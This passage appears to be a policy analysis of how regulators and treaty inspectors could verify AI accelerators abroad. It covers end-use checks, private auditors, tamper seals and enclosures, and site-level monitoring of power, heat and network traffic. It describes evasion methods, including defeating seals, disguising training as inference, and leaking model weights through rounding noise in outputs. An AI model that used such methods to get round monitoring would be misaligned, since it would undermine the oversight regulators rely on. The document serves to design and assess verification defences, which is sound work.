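The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year, according to Grunewald. These are visits to foreign buyers to see whether they have the goods and are using them as agreed. The checks have to cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to chips. Inspecting the 2.4 million legacy accelerators abroad at the IAPS rate would alone take 2,016 visits.

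Staffing is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the Bureau for fiscal 2027, and $6 million is a little over 1% of that. But the Bureau has few people in the right places. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia. If half of the 2,016 visits were in that region, the officer would have to make four every working day.

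The Bureau's procedures are not ready either. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how the Bureau looked for goods diverted to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Staff had written guidelines for choosing which shipments to check, but most of those the auditors interviewed did not know about or use them. One searched shipments up to a year old, and another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment. They worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets because the Bureau's computer systems were not designed for the job.

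Surprise inspections are also difficult. Before a check, the Bureau's staff notify the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. A regulator could keep the exact day secret from the company, but it usually needs the host government's cooperation, and someone could pass on the date.

Enforcement after a check is slow. The Bureau opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the audited period and had closed only seven. Cases generally take four to five years. Most of an H100's remaining useful life could pass in that time, so the regulator needs a faster penalty, such as refusing the buyer's next licence while the case is open.

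The audit covered a sudden expansion of controls on ordinary dual-use goods, many of which are much harder to trace than a rack of AI servers. The Bureau would still have to recruit and train its inspectors well before a stop order.

### Auditors whom the importer pays

Grunewald proposes that private firms do most of the inspecting. Importers would have to hire an auditor accredited by the Bureau, which would approve each auditor's plan and penalise firms that did not carry it out. The auditors might be accounting firms, companies such as SGS that already test and inspect goods, or manufacturers. The Bureau could require an audit as a condition of a licence, or exempt importers from licensing if they used an auditor.

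The main advantage is that the number of auditors would grow with the number of chips without Congress having to raise the Bureau's budget. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 people could run it. No accreditation system existed when Avellar described the Bureau's options in July 2026.

An importer who chooses and pays the auditor will prefer one who finds nothing. The threat of losing accreditation helps only if the Bureau can tell when an auditor has been careless or dishonest. It could repeat 5% of audits itself, without telling the auditor which ones. By the same sampling formula, a firm that approved 100 bad sites would have a 99% chance of being caught, but a firm that approved only one, for a valued customer, would have a 5% chance. The Bureau could make such favors less likely by assigning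 auditors at random and collecting their fees itself.

Manufacturers have the best technical knowledge and already do some of this work. NVIDIA says it will continue to verify chips at customers' sites after shipment. It could also supply the exact times its chips should take to finish a test. But a manufacturer that reports a customer for smuggling may lose that customer. The replicas in the Supermicro case also allegedly deceived the manufacturer's auditors before anyone tried to deceive Commerce with them.

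The same replicas were ready for both audits, which suggests that the test matters more than who conducts it. A private auditor who restarts 59 servers and times a computation will learn more than a government officer who reads 59 labels. Treaty parties would still want their own inspectors or an international body, because neither side would trust a firm the other had hired.

### Inspections by video and by post

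Inspecting chips by video would avoid most of the travel. An auditor directs someone with a camera through the building, chooses servers on the spot and asks to see their labels. Avellar notes that owners can stage a video tour more easily than an in-person visit, or use AI to generate the video. CSET also judged video not secure enough.

The regulator could supply its own cameras and give them post-quantum keys, so that nobody could forge their signatures. But an owner could still point the camera at a replica, or at a screen playing video of someone else's data centre. The timed test is also much less useful over video, because the auditor can't check for hidden cables. Video is therefore better suited to cases where little would be lost if the owner cheated, such as a hospital with 64 old GPUs, and some of those owners should also get a surprise visit.

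In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends selected chips to a laboratory, which can take its time examining them and run a timed test that rules out outside help. But receiving a chip shows only that the owner could obtain it, not where it had been. A smuggler in Shenzhen could courier a chip to Singapore overnight, and its owner there could mail it to the laboratory the next day. The laboratory also couldn't rely on the chip's signature to confirm that it had received the right one.

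Mailing chips is expensive for a large site. If removing one chip put its eight-chip server out of service for a week, sending 59 chips from different servers would idle 472 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the owner would lose about $160,000, more than 50 times the cost of a visit implied by IAPS's figures.

### When the owner says no

Of the 676 checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94, or about one in seven, unverified. A check was rated unverified if the buyer would not cooperate or let the officer in, or if officers could not find the business or trace the goods. After an unverified check, Bureau staff were supposed to put the parties on a watch list and nominate them for the Bureau's Unverified List, but they did not always complete these steps.

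Refusing a chip inspection should automatically leave the owner worse off than an honest inspection would. An export regulator can treat every chip at the site as missing when the owner next applies for a licence. Treaty parties can assume the site holds as many chips as it could power, which would put the company in the earlier example well over its limit. A long delay should count as a refusal too, because an owner who keeps inspectors at the gate for two days can use the time to fill racks.

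Some owners will refuse inspection because they have legitimate secrets. A data centre may hold customers' records or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of an unreleased model. Inspectors do not need to see either. The owner can move the customer's work off a server, remove its drives and let the inspectors start it with a test program that both sides have already examined. Afterwards the owner can clear the memory and put everything back.

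Interrupting the work may be a bigger problem than secrecy. If the 10,000 chips are training one model, stopping 59 servers could stall every chip. At $2 per chip an hour, each hour of delay would cost $20,000, several times the price of the visit. Training programs regularly save their progress, so the owner could ask inspectors to wait until the next save and watch the chosen servers in the meantime.

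Governments have accepted similar intrusions before. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. But Baker assumed that the chips' own mechanisms would do much of the verification and that inspectors would mainly check that these mechanisms were present and intact. If the mechanisms depend on forgeable signatures, inspectors will have more to check and will need more access from owners.

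Even frequent inspections leave long gaps. If inspectors make an average of three random visits in six months, someone who removes a chip the day after one visit has about two months before the next. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in place. Seals could also show whether anyone had opened a server between visits.

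## Seals and tags, and what their failures teach

A seal might preserve an inspector's findings until the next visit. Johnston (2006), in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, distinguishes seals from locks and tags, which people often confuse with them. A lock delays or discourages entry. A seal leaves evidence of entry but may be too weak to prevent it. A tag identifies a particular object or container.

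The serial-number stickers in the Supermicro case were tags. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) uses "lifting" to mean moving a tag from one object to another without being detected.

A seal cannot stop an owner who doesn't mind getting caught. In January 2006 Iran openly removed seals at its Natanz enrichment plant that had been placed there by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council within weeks, according to *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*. Many seals also provide no information until an inspector returns to read them. In a June 2026 resolution, the board complained that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA 2026). A chip regulator would have the same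 problem with an owner who let inspectors in once and then shut them out.

### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

IAEA inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2023 they verified 26,000, according to the agency's figures. The seals go on containers of nuclear material, on important equipment in nuclear plants and on the agency's own instruments.

The traditional seal, in service since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Staff scratch a random pattern inside each cap before sending it out. At the next visit, the inspector looks for damage to the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff check the pattern. The inspector therefore leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was genuine.

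The IAEA's replacement, the field verifiable passive seal, is no larger than a coin. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, needs no battery and can be attached without tools. Its parts are etched with unique patterns. An inspector checks the patterns on site with a handheld reader and reference photographs, and gets an immediate result. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to track by hand. In 2025 the IAEA reported that the new seal was still gradually replacing the old one.

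Convenience was only part of the reason for the change. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) points out that the longer a seal design stays in use, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it, and the metal cap had been in use for more than 45 years. Replacing it was still difficult because the agency had to balance security against cost and ease of use, as its engineers explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021).

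The agency also uses active seals, which need power. In a typical one, electronics send light through a loop of optical fibre and record any interruption. A new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had reached eight facilities in four countries by the time of the 2025 report. In some stores of spent fuel, inspectors have stopped sealing every cask and instead installed a laser curtain, which detects anyone or anything entering the area. Five facilities had one by the end of 2024.

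### 244 seals, all defeated

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than 15 years attacking seals. The team defined defeating a seal as opening and resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the usual inspection detecting anything, so simply tearing a seal off didn't count.

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reports successful attacks on all 94 seal designs studied. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports the same for all 244 designs studied by then. One practised person with cheap, widely available tools could defeat each design. The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each of the 244.

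| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More than half of these designs were in use for critical applications, and about 19%, or roughly 46, had a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston does not say which ones, so the results do not show how secure any particular IAEA seal is.

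More expensive seals were barely more secure. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Defeat time had a correlation of 0.10 with price and 0.19 with technical sophistication, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The evidence behind these defeats varies in quality. The team developed 393 attacks and confirmed 7% of them in blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Less formal tests confirmed another 7%. For just over half, users who saw a demonstration or heard a briefing agreed that the attack would work, and for the remaining third the team relied on its own judgement. Some attacks might therefore have failed against an alert inspector. The defeat times also leave out practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack.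 But a government trying to evade a treaty could assign a whole laboratory to the task, so the study may understate what inspectors would face.

Electronic and fibre-optic seals were also vulnerable. The first 94 designs included three electronic seals and two fibre-optic ones. Johnston and colleagues later wrote that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. The Vulnerability Assessment Team, by then at Argonne National Laboratory, also reported defeating widely used electronic and fibre-optic models.

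Electronic seals can have the same weakness as legacy accelerators. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Schwier, 2014) describes the agency's plan for instruments to sign their data with standard public-key methods, which at the time were RSA and elliptic curves, and to keep the private keys in tamper-protected hardware. If a regulator bought such a seal to make up for forgeable attestations, anyone who could forge the chip's messages might be able to forge the seal's too. A passive seal avoids this problem because it has no private key for an attacker to compute.

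### Why inspectors still use seals

Nuclear inspectors kept using seals after these results. The IAEA's 2025 report still calls containment and sealing "one of the most important elements" of its verification work. The usual defence of seals is that nobody relies on them alone. Georgia Tech's account of the inspectors' toolkit describes seals, cameras and radiation monitors working together between visits, some of them unannounced. Someone who can defeat a seal in 43 seconds must also avoid the cameras and finish before an inspector arrives.

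How much a camera adds depends on how often it takes a picture. According to the IAEA, its cameras take one as often as every second or as rarely as every ten minutes, depending on the site. With ten minutes between pictures, a 43-second attack has about a 7% chance of appearing in one. That interval may be short enough in a nuclear store, because moving the material takes a crane and much more time. Removing a server that weighs over 100 kilograms also takes longer than opening its seal.

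Data centres are harder to monitor by camera than closed fuel stores because people work on the equipment constantly. A picture of a crane moving in a closed fuel store is suspicious, whereas a picture of two technicians lifting out a server may show an ordinary repair. The camera would have to show clearly which server left and which one replaced it, and inspectors would have to check whether anyone reported the work.

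### Choosing a seal for a hostile owner

The median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes, so even a short test by skilled attackers would expose many bad designs before a regulator bought 100,000 seals. Johnston and colleagues recommend choosing testers who enjoy finding faults, and not punishing them when they succeed. Baker and colleagues also want adversarial testing of AI verification equipment. A regulator could pay one team to attack each proposed seal for a month and a second team to attack the improved version. It should keep the attack methods secret but tell treaty partners whether the seal passed.

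Testing should also cover false alarms. White and colleagues built a seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour without any tampering and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wire. If 6% of the seals in a data centre with 1,250 servers gave false alarms, the owner could open 75 servers, holding 600 accelerators, and blame faulty seals. The prototypes also darkened with age. Some looked tampered with after three or four months at room temperature, and at 55°C they darkened noticeably within four days, so a seal for the hot side of a server rack would have to tolerate heat better.

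Training inspectors may improve security more than buying better seals. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the model of seal they use and to practise on defeated samples. A regulator could measure their skill by secretly adding a few defeated seals to their rounds.

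The regulator also needs to record each seal's individual features, such as its etched pattern, before the seal reaches the site. A serial number isn't enough because a counterfeiter can copy it. The regulator should keep the record with its signed inventory, outside the owner's control.

Whoever chooses the seal should assume that the owner has time, skill and money. In domestic security, a company protects its own building from thieves, but under a treaty, as Johnston and colleagues point out, the suspected cheat owns the building and inspectors are outside it most of the time. Inspectors may not even be allowed to attach the seal. Replacing seals regularly and changing designs every few years would give the owner less time to prepare.

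Johnston's team proposed a different kind of seal that stores a secret when the inspector installs it and erases the secret if anyone opens it. A counterfeiter would not know what secret to put in the copy. One prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of opening and a matching code that only headquarters can check. This would also help catch private auditors who skip a visit, since they would not know the code to report. But the team was promoting its own invention, so a regulator should have someone else try to defeat it.

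### Sealing a rack or a server

Suppose 59 servers at the data centre with 10,000 accelerators have passed the timed test, so inspectors can be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% of its 1,250 servers are replicas. If the inspectors sealed every server before leaving, they could stay that confident after they left, but they could not become more confident, because a seal on an untested replica only shows that the replica is still there.

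Sealing the racks would be quicker. With four servers to a rack, the site would need 313 seals, one for each door. But a seal protects only the opening it is attached to, and an ordinary server rack also has removable side panels and many holes for air and cables. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that inspectors need a tamper-indicating enclosure, a container whose walls also show damage, to detect someone who avoids the door.

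Inspectors could bring their own cabinets, as the IAEA does for some of its instruments, with a powder-coated finish that makes repairs easier to see. Checking a whole hall of cabinets by eye would be slow and unreliable. Smartt and Gastelum warn that fine visual patterns that work on a small seal are impractical on a large cabinet panel, and that ordinary wear can look like damage. Sealing each server's case, or only the tray that holds its accelerators, leaves less surface to check. In many designs, it would also let technicians replace fans, drives and power supplies without breaking the seal.

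The 2.4 million legacy accelerators assumed to be abroad would fill 300,000 eight-chip servers. Checking one seal on each server once a year would take more than eleven times as many checks as the IAEA made in 2023, so a regulator would probably have to reserve seals for the sites where diversion is most likely.

### Tagging the circuit board

A good tag would let inspectors recognise an individual accelerator, which the timed test cannot do. At the first inspection, they would photograph a small area of each accelerator's circuit board under fixed lighting to record random details such as surface texture and solder shape. A computer could compare a later photograph with the first. Because the details are part of the board, nobody could move them to a replica.

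Many companies already put radio tags on their equipment, but these are much weaker evidence. Johnston's team started with no knowledge of such tags and demonstrated five ways to defeat them in two weeks, using less than $20 of parts. The team warns that organisations often adopt a device to keep track of their property and then gradually start treating it as security. A radio tag can help an honest owner find a server or an inspector find the board to photograph.

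A photograph of the board does not identify the processor soldered to it. A well-equipped workshop could move a working processor to another board and leave a dead one in its place. The photograph should therefore include the edge of the processor package and the surrounding board, if the heat sink leaves that edge visible. Finding a dead processor on the right board would then give an inspector reason to look more closely.

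Repairs disrupt tags less than seals. Opening a server breaks its seal but leaves the board's features unchanged, and if a technician replaces the board, the inspector can photograph the new one. But a tag doesn't show where the board was between inspections, and inspectors would usually have to open the server to read it.

### An enclosure with its own key

When a legacy accelerator's attestations become forgeable, an added enclosure could restore some of the lost assurance. The enclosure would be a box around the server or its accelerator tray, with sensors in the walls and a small processor that holds a post-quantum key. The regulator would send the enclosure a nonce, and the enclosure would reply with a signed statement that its sensors had detected no opening.

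Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, has built monitoring devices that do something similar. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of a device for sealing containers. The first shared its secret keys with the inspectors, so anyone who stole a copy could forge its messages. The second generated its own private key and never released it. The third added a signing authority, run by the inspectors, to certify each device's public key before installation, so that the plant's operator could not substitute another. If the device detects tampering, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key that alerts the inspectors.

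A regulator could follow the same steps with ML-DSA. Each enclosure would generate its key in the regulator's laboratory, where the regulator would certify the public key before installing the enclosure around a server that had just passed inspection. Sandia's first generation used shared secret keys, which Shor's algorithm would not break either, but treaty partners could not settle a dispute with a message authenticated by a shared key, because both sides could have produced it. Battery life limited the cryptography in Sandia's devices, but an enclosure in a data centre could use mains power, with a battery for outages.

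The enclosure could also answer location checks in place of the chips. The checks would then locate the chips only if an inspector saw them go into the enclosure and nobody has opened it since. The enclosure would not show what firmware the chips ran or what they computed. Checking those would need other equipment, such as a network tap.

A lost signal from an enclosure has to count as a warning, since an owner could otherwise cut the cable and remove the chips. This is practical only if the equipment rarely fails. The IAEA says its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems exceeded 99.9% availability, measured by failures per use. If enclosures did as well, about one of the 1,250 at the site would fail per round of use, and an inspector could check it.

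Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems in verification, and nobody has yet shown that one would withstand a determined owner. The enclosure must let out roughly 10 kilowatts of heat from an eight-chip server, so its walls need openings for air or coolant pipes, and the sensors must cover those too. The owner will also worry that the enclosure contains a listening device. To address this, inspectors could bring more enclosures than they need and let the owner pick some at random to take apart.

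An owner may still extract the key from one enclosure, given enough time. Each enclosure should therefore have its own key, so that extracting one would expose only one server. Baker suggests at least three layers of defence when inspectors check chips under a treaty. These could include an enclosure, cameras and random timed tests.

### When technicians need to open the server

Repairs are the main difficulty for every kind of seal. A cask of spent fuel can stay closed for years, but at the fault rate Meta recorded for its H100s, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have about 900 faults a year. The table shows how many seals legitimate repairs alone would break between visits, assuming that technicians have to open a server for half of the faults and that the faults are spread at random.

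| Time since the last visit | Servers with broken seals | Racks of four with broken seals |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Two months | 6% | 21% |
| Six months | 16% | 51% |
| One year | 30% | 76% |

Seals on the racks would be nearly useless after a year, because the owner would have an innocent explanation for most of the broken ones. Seals on the servers would stay useful longer, but a dishonest owner could still remove accelerators during legitimate repairs. With 450 repairs a year and eight accelerators in each server, the owner could remove as many as 3,600 a year.

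Inspectors could respond by testing every server with a broken seal. After two months, there would be about 73 of these, and one team could test them in about 12 hours at ten minutes each. If the seals are sound, this would find even a single replica installed since the last visit, which random testing alone would almost certainly miss. It would not show whether a genuine chip had been taken elsewhere and returned. Inspectors should also test a random sample of servers with intact seals, in case the owner has learned to defeat the seals.

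Nuclear inspectors expect a similar problem at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where someone will have to attach and remove seals on transport casks almost every day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* says that doing all this work themselves would overburden IAEA inspectors. The agency already lets operators attach seals or remove them, but not both. A chip regulator could adopt the same rule. The owner's technicians could break a seal whenever a server failed, but only an independent auditor could test the repaired server and seal it again.

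At this site, the auditor would reseal about nine servers each week. At the $3,000 per visit implied by the IAPS estimate, weekly visits would cost $156,000 a year, or about $16 per accelerator. That is roughly six times the cost of IAPS's random inspections, although the auditor would visit much more often. If the visits followed a fixed timetable, the regulator would still need some surprise inspections.

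The owner could also keep spare servers that an inspector has already tested and sealed. When a server failed, technicians would replace the whole machine and store the broken one, with its seal intact, until the inspector's next visit. Covering two months of repairs would take about 75 spares. At $25,000 each, the 600 accelerators in them would cost $15 million, which few owners would accept. If the accelerators had lost 90% of their value, the cost would fall to $1.5 million, so this method suits old accelerators better than new ones.

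Seals are most useful on chips that nobody is running. The company in the earlier counting example kept 1,000 spare H100s on shelves. Inspectors could test a sample, lock all the spares in a storeroom and seal the door, with a camera or laser curtain inside. An export regulator would then have evidence that the chips had stayed in the room, and a treaty that limited working chips could leave them out of the company's total until someone opened the door.

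## Monitoring the whole data centre

Seals and timed tests require inspectors to have access to individual servers. A regulator can also estimate what a site is doing by measuring the electricity, heat, data and equipment that go in and out. This monitoring doesn't depend on the chips' keys, but it is much better at estimating the most computing a site could be doing than at showing which chips are inside.

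### From megawatts to chips

The electricity supply sets the firmest limit, because no chip can run without power. A regulator could install a meter where the cables enter the site and check the ratings of the transformers and switchboards behind it. Suppose the site can draw 70 MW, and each H100 needs 1.4 kW including its share of cooling, networking and other overheads. The site can then run at most

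70,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 50,000 accelerators.

Efficiency varies between sites. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kW on average during training and 8.5 kW at most, or 0.9 to 1.1 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power used by a large site's computing equipment. Together, these figures give 1.1 to 1.6 kW per chip, so the site could run between 44,000 and 64,000 H100s.

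The chip model makes a bigger difference. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW site for Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs. The same power would have supported 108,000 H100s, 86,000 GB200s limited to 960 watts each, or 74,000 GB200s at their full 1,200 watts. Meta expected each GB200 to do about 2.4 times the training work of an H100 at the lower setting and 2.5 times at the higher one. The last two rows of the table scale these figures down to 70 MW. The scaled figures may be about a tenth too high, because Meta's 150 MW excluded most of the power needed to cool the building.

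| What the 70 MW site contains | Power per chip | Chips | Training work, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, low draw and overhead | 1.1 kW | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| H100s, original estimate | 1.4 kW | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| H100s, high draw and overhead | 1.6 kW | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| GB200s limited to 960 W | 1.7 kW | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| GB200s at 1,200 W | 2.0 kW | 35,000 | 86,000 |

The estimate can also go out of date without any new construction. *Google Omaha* covers a site where Epoch AI thinks Google uses four generations of its own chips. It estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW now and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. A regulator who assumed today's ratio of computing to power would expect only about 332,000 for 395 MW.

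Even with the right model, the limit of 50,000 chips holds only if they run at full power. Ardestani and colleagues projected that cutting a GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%, so an owner can run more chips on the same supply by slowing them all slightly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its peak. A site that draws half its maximum power could therefore be half empty, or full of chips that are idle most of the time.

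Power readings are weaker evidence for an export regulator, which needs to know that chips haven't left. If 4,000 of the 10,000 accelerators in the licensed data centre were missing, the site would draw 5.6 MW less. The owner could make up the difference by running electric heaters, which would cost about $3.9 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the $100 million the missing chips would have cost new.

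The regulator should use its own meters. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks consistently overstated consumption, and corrected their readings with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Inspectors would also have to seal the meters and look for generators and cables that bypass them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that an owner could put a data centre inside a power plant.

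### Heat, and the view from orbit

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the cooling system provides a second estimate. This is most useful when the owner may have a hidden power source. Where water carries the heat away, inspectors can measure how much flows and how much it warms up:

heat per second = water per second × 4.2 kJ per kg per °C × temperature rise.

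Removing 70 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 1,700 kg of water a second. An error of half a degree in measuring that rise would change the heat estimate by 5%, equivalent to 2,500 H100s. The cooling equipment's electricity use is a worse guide because it depends on the weather. At Meta's site, it rose in summer and sometimes briefly exceeded the planners' allowance.

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding large sites through news and satellite images, then combining the images with building permits and company disclosures to estimate power and computing capacity. The researchers count the cooling fans and measure their diameter and the size of each cooling unit. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI warns that the estimate can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on fan speed.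 If fans that suggested 70 MW were cooling only 35 MW, the estimate would fall from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is more confident, calling the margins surprisingly narrow when researchers can check the images against permits and hardware specifications. That may be true of American companies, but a government hiding a data centre would not publish its permits. Other countries might also struggle to reproduce the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

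Infrared images can reveal heat from a building whose purpose isn't obvious. Wasil and colleagues think this is particularly promising for finding concealed sites, though an owner could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. They cite the IAEA, which uses satellite images to assess what states declare and to plan inspections. It makes sense to use satellite images the same way here, since they show roughly how large a site is but not which chips it holds or what those chips are computing.

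### Data and equipment crossing the boundary

A data centre has an internal network that connects its chips to each other and an external one that connects the site to the outside world. The external network carries far less data. Meta gave each GB200 an internal connection of 800 gigabits per second, which for 50,000 chips adds up to 40 million gigabits per second. If the same chips were answering users' questions, each might produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Even with 200 bytes of overhead per token, the whole site would send out only about 160 gigabits per second.

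*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every external connection to the data centre. The gateway hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the regulator. The regulator later picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and compares the results. Checking 3,200 random records would give a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported one in a thousand.

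The owner could try to hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those parts. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's components, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

Some information could still leak out through the answers. When a language model's computation is repeated, tiny rounding differences can change its output, and the regulator has to tolerate them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 busy GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, and the site with 50,000 could do so in about nine days. The gateway also doesn't prevent secret work inside the building, and it can limit leaks only if inspectors have ruled out any other cable or radio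 link.

External traffic is weak evidence of the number of chips, because a cluster can train for weeks without sending anything out. The internal network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would give better evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead of analysing it. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the rest of the site. Each group could still run a model that answers users' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently share the updates that a large training run needs.

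Cameras at the doors would help inspectors update their count as servers arrive and leave, but errors would accumulate. If 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each left the site every year and the people reviewing the footage missed one in fifty, the count would be wrong by 160 accelerators after a year and 800 after five. A server is hard to carry out unnoticed, but an accelerator removed from one would fit in a bag, so cameras work best alongside seals on the servers. The cameras provide no evidence about what the chips do.

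### Telling training from other work

Treaty parties may want to ban large training runs while allowing other uses of the same chips. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether physical signals could distinguish the two.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine GPU models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the disguised workloads that were hardest to detect. The method relies on the owner being unable to alter the readings. On an older chip whose signatures can be forged, the owner could replay readings from an innocent job.

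An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of language models and other programs. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

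They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught at least 99% of cases for three of them. The fourth mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference, and the software caught between 48% and 88% of cases, depending on the model. An extra rule for detecting the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. But each probe covers only one GPU, so the 70 MW site would need 50,000 of them.

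*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter for the whole facility could be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use pulses. Inference has no steady rhythm of this kind. The software looks for a strong pulse whose frequency changes only gradually, because overheating or slow components can alter the timing of a real run.

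In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility's billing meter would be far too slow, but suitable meters are not unusual. Checking every five minutes at that false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the results over longer periods.

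The most effective of eight disguises varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days without training. With this disguise, a small model also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has measured the increase for a large model.

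These results come from simulated data, and Meta's experience suggests they may not hold in a real data centre. The pulses from real training can strain the electricity grid, so Ardestani and colleagues wrote software that fills the gaps between bursts with useless calculations. They report that it removed the training pulses from a very large cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. An operator can turn it on with a single setting. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar disguise and still detected every run, so Meta's cluster may still produce weaker pulses that its charts don't show. Testing the detector on power readings from that cluster would help show whether it can find them.

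Batteries could also smooth the load. A regulator could place a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or measure the batteries, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Banning smoothing would be difficult because grid operators have good reasons to want it.

Detecting a pulse doesn't prove that a company has broken a treaty, because some inference work and some chips' power controls also run in regular cycles. If the treaty allows small training runs, the regulator also has to work out how large the detected run is. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

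### How much work an energy bill can hide

Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared work an owner could do without raising total energy use above what the declared work might plausibly have used. It assumes that the regulator has a perfect meter and can confirm that the declared work ran.

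The owner's opportunity comes from the varying energy cost of arithmetic. On an A100, one 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), partly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Simple 8-bit operations could add as little as 0.51. An owner could run the declared work with numbers that are cheap to process and spend the saved energy on something else:

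hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (2.19 − 1.10) + uncertainty about idle energy] ÷ 0.51.

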